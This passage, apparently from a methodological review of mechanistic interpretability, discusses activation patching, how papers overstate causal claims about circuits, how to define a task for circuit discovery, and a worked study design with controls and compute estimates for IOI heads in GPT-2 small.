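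Joshi and colleagues suggest that transportability could help researchers predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will affect. They present this as an open research question, and the main obstacle is probably finding the right z.

### Does the wording match the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues classify claims with Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs:

- *Association*: does an activation predict the behaviour?
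- *Intervention*: does changing the activation change the behaviour, on average?
- *Counterfactual*: for this particular input, would the output have been different if the activation had been different?

They place activation patching on the intervention rung. In their view, patching a set of components shows that changing them is enough to shift the output. Papers often call the set "the mechanism", which suggests that the components are necessary and that no other set would do. As one practical step towards closing this gap, they endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to run both noising and denoising.

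To see how common such gaps are, they ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to compare the rung of each paper's method with the rung its wording implied. In the codebook, "correlates with" was on the association rung, "mediates" was on the intervention rung, and "encodes", "the circuit" and "These heads perform the IOI task" were on the counterfactual rung.

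Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% used wording above the rung of their method. Most of these were one rung too high, but 12.4% of all claims were two rungs too high, typically because a paper used a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. The rate of overstated claims averaged 64% in the 16 papers on circuit discovery and 35% in the seven on applied work. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the text, so a shortage of space doesn't explain the strong wording.

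The rate is uncertain. When the same AI model scored the claims again with a single fixed prompt, the rate fell to 41.9%. Seven AI models also classified every claim, and their agreement about the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the 0.6 target the researchers had set in advance. The scoring ignored hedges such as "may encode", and some authors surely write "the circuit" to mean the one they found. Removing the gaps that came only from such conventions gives a rate of 47%. Joshi and colleagues describe the result as a measure of how readers could misread the papers, and warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are wrong.

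The ladder also fits neural networks less well than it fits patients, because a researcher can observe the same prompt both with and without a patch. Joshi and colleagues propose testing necessity by asking whether the output on one prompt would change if the components were set to zero, and a researcher can run that test directly. They anticipate this objection and argue that a counterfactual requires a model of what stays fixed, but they leave open when patching meets this condition. A patching experiment does specify what stays fixed: the prompt, the weights and everything computed before the patch.

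A patching result therefore falls short of "the mechanism" mainly in scope and uniqueness. Rerunning one prompt can't show what happens on other prompts or rule out a second circuit. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about uniqueness, which they treat as separate from the rungs.

Their checklist for authors covers both problems. Authors report the exact quantity measured, the rung of the method and of the claim, the remaining alternatives, the settings varied, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies "and not beyond". The last item may be the most useful, because authors can fill it in without agreeing about rungs. The part about rungs needs work, because the checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, while the codebook puts "encodes" on the top rung.

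### What should a circuit be a circuit of?

If circuits depend on the prompts, researchers have to decide what a circuit is supposed to explain. Four answers are in use.

Wu and colleagues propose defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. A model may process sentences differently even when people group them under one grammatical rule, such as subject–verb agreement. Grouping prompts by how the model processes them should better predict which ones an intervention will affect.

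An obvious objection is that the new definition is circular. If a circuit fails on a new template, the failure counts, under the ordinary definition of IOI, against the claim that the model has one circuit for the task. Under the new definition, the template belongs to a different task, so no prompt could ever show that a task uses two circuits.

Definitions like this can still be useful. Doctors define tuberculosis by the bacterium that causes it rather than by the cough, which works because a laboratory can detect the bacterium independently of the symptoms. Circuits have no such test yet: Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit, and the circuit a search finds depends on the ablation, the counterfactual and the number of edges.

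Tasks may not have sharp boundaries. In the boxes task, circuits in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for neighbouring positions in the list had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions. If an index of 0.6 or more counts as the same circuit, each position belongs to the same task as its neighbour, but the first and last belong to different tasks.

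*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tried to find such groups automatically. It scored every edge on each prompt, clustered prompts with similar scores and searched for a circuit in each cluster. The clusters separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, the researchers focused on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction. The clusters mostly kept these variants apart, and the resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups. The researchers had also given the method the expected number of variants. They treat the clusters as hypotheses, which avoids the circularity as long as someone then tests them on new prompts.

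*Query Circuits* looks for the edges behind the model's answer to a single question, which avoids averaging over prompts that may use different mechanisms. The method collects nine paraphrases of the question, builds a circuit from each paraphrase and from the original, tests all ten circuits on the original question and keeps the best. On MMLU exam questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 0.6 on average, where 1 is a perfect match to the model's output and 0 is a poor one. Without the paraphrases, the search needed about 52% of the edges to do as well.

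That comparison is biased in the method's favor, because the same score is used to select the circuit and to evaluate it. If each of ten independent circuits had a 20% chance of reaching 0.6 by luck, the best of them would reach it 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Some evidence suggests that the selected circuit's score is not due to luck alone. On 32 prompts about gender, removing gender-related features found in the best circuit reduced GPT-2 small's bias by 0.81 logits, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit. Testing the selected circuit with a second counterfactual that wasn't used in the selection would give a fairer score.

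*Attribution graphs* also explains single prompts, but it traces features through a substitute model trained to imitate parts of the original. *Query Circuits* argues that these substitutes often reproduce the original's activations poorly, so the graph may describe the substitute rather than the original model. The tracing method from Franco and colleagues doesn't use a substitute, but it still compares a head's attention with what it would be without certain signals.

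The more basic objection is that an explanation of one prompt doesn't predict how the model processes any other prompt. To generalize the explanation, a researcher has to say which other prompts the model processes the same way, which brings back the problem of defining a task.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that a search could return a probability distribution over circuits, with the circuits found by bootstrap resampling as a first approximation. This would show uncertainty about the circuit that a single diagram leaves out.

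A bootstrap measures uncertainty about an average, and that uncertainty shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows, even when the prompts use different mechanisms. Suppose 60% of prompts rely on one edge, 40% rely equally on another, and the cutoff admits only one of them. A large enough dataset will give the same edge in every resample, even though the resulting circuit fails on 40% of the prompts. Méloux and colleagues want future work to separate the noise of the method from real variation between prompts. Until then, bootstrapping each kind of prompt separately would give results that are easier to interpret than bootstrapping the whole dataset.

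The remaining option is to keep studying IOI or addition as people define them, but require that a circuit also work on variants left out of the search. Leaving them out is essential. The circuit from the mixed dataset would have passed a transfer test between addition and boxes because the search included both tasks.

The best objection is that researchers choose which variants to try, and no list of variants is complete because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the possible templates are endless. Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits may explain the same behavior, like the circuits with little overlap in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.

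This option still seems the best default, because researchers can disprove a claim by testing it on a new prompt. It also works well with the others. Researchers can use clusters to choose which variants to test, single-prompt circuits to help explain a failure, and resampling to check whether a difference is larger than the noise.

### A worked study design

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether certain heads in GPT-2 small carry the position of the repeated name. The researcher uses ten of the 15 IOI templates for the search and the other five for the test. With 50 prompts per template for each of the two name orders, this gives 1,000 search prompts and 500 test prompts. The "runs" column counts patched runs.

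| Check | Procedure | Result that would count against the claim | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two counterfactuals | Patch each of the 144 heads from a prompt with the position reversed, then from one with different names in the same positions | The chosen heads respond as much to names as to position | 288,000 |
| Two metrics | Compute logit difference and KL divergence from every run | The heads stand out on only one metric | None |
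| Held-out templates | Patch the chosen heads together on the 500 test prompts, with both counterfactuals | Reversing the position no longer changes the preferred name | 1,000 |
| Random heads | Repeat the held-out test with 100 random sets of the same size from the same layers | Random sets often do as much | 100,000 |
| Unrelated donors | Patch each test prompt from 25 other prompts with the same position and 25 with the opposite position | Both groups of donors have the same effect | 25,000 |
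| Resampling | Redraw the saved effects 1,000 times and choose the heads again | The chosen heads keep changing | None |

Researchers should write down their success criteria before running the experiment. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) did this for a patch meant to make a model obey a constraint. The patch had to raise the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting wrong one by more than 1.0 where the constraint applied, and change it by no more than 1.0 where the constraint was absent. The second condition catches patches that push the model towards one answer regardless of the prompt.

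Patching from unrelated donors can show that an effect depends little on the information being patched. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) tested patches that recover a model's answers to puzzles. In one Qwen model, activations from a clean run on the same puzzle recovered 61% of the answers. A single fixed activation, used for all 31 puzzles, recovered 55%, and replacing activations with zeros recovered 16%. There were too few puzzles to tell whether same-puzzle activations work better than the fixed one, but most of the effect evidently doesn't require information about the particular puzzle.

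Other studies pass this kind of control. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), which studies words whose usual meaning is overridden by the prompt, compared its patch with 50 controls that used activations from different items. The matched patch beat every control in every model. If the controls are comparable, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 51 for each model.

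In the IOI design, unrelated donors can also support the claim, because a position signal should work whatever names the donor contains. Based on earlier results from Wang and colleagues, patching the S-Inhibition heads should give a logit difference of about 2.5 when the donors have different names but the same position, and about −2.0 when they have the opposite position.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, used both kinds of control. The task was to complete patterns of arbitrary words that follow the rule ABA or ABB. Given only the first two words and no examples, Gemma 2-2B followed ABA 1% of the time. Patching 16 heads from a donor prompt with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%. When the donor followed ABB instead, the same two words led to an ABB answer. In a version with one example, Wessel patched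 only the heads thought to carry the rule. In Llama 3.1-8B, donors that shared no words with the prompt worked as well as matched donors, at 83% each. In Gemma, donors with no shared words had about two-thirds of the effect of matched donors, so those heads seem to carry information about the particular words as well as the rule.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) compute how many standard deviations a circuit's score lies above the mean score of random circuits of the same size, in the CircuitKIT paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. With 100 random sets of heads, a researcher can also count how many score at least as high as the chosen heads.

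Resampling should redraw whole templates as well as prompts. Prompts from one template resemble each other, so they give less information than the same number of independent prompts. If the correlation between effects within a template is 0.3, 100 prompts from each of ten templates give about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) = 33 independent prompts. Writing ten more templates would help far more than filling the old ones with new names. Joshi and colleagues made the same adjustment in their pilot study by redrawing papers instead of individual claims.

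The full design requires 414,000 patched runs, plus 4,500 ordinary runs to save the clean and counterfactual activations. At about 20 tokens a prompt, that is roughly 8 million tokens. A single graphics card can run these through a model as small as GPT-2 in well under an hour. The controls account for less than a third of the total. Wessel ran the Gemma experiments on a laptop and the larger models on one graphics card.

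Patching edges takes much more compute. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts with two counterfactuals would take 65 million runs, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct has nearly 12 times as many edges. A researcher can instead search with a gradient approximation and use exact patching for the few hundred edges that matter to the claim. Resampling still takes little compute if the researcher saves each prompt's edge scores, since each new draw only requires averaging them again.

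The results then determine what the researcher can claim. If the heads pass on the ten search templates and fail on the other five, the researcher can report an average effect and name the ten templates. If the unrelated donors all have the same effect, the heads matter, but the researcher must drop the claim about position. Passing every check would support the claim that these heads carry the position of the repeated name in GPT-2 small, in sentences like the ones tested. To extend that claim to sentences where both names repeat, the researcher would have to predict what the heads do there and run a few hundred more prompts. Calling the heads *the* mechanism would also require searching for other routes, including backup heads.
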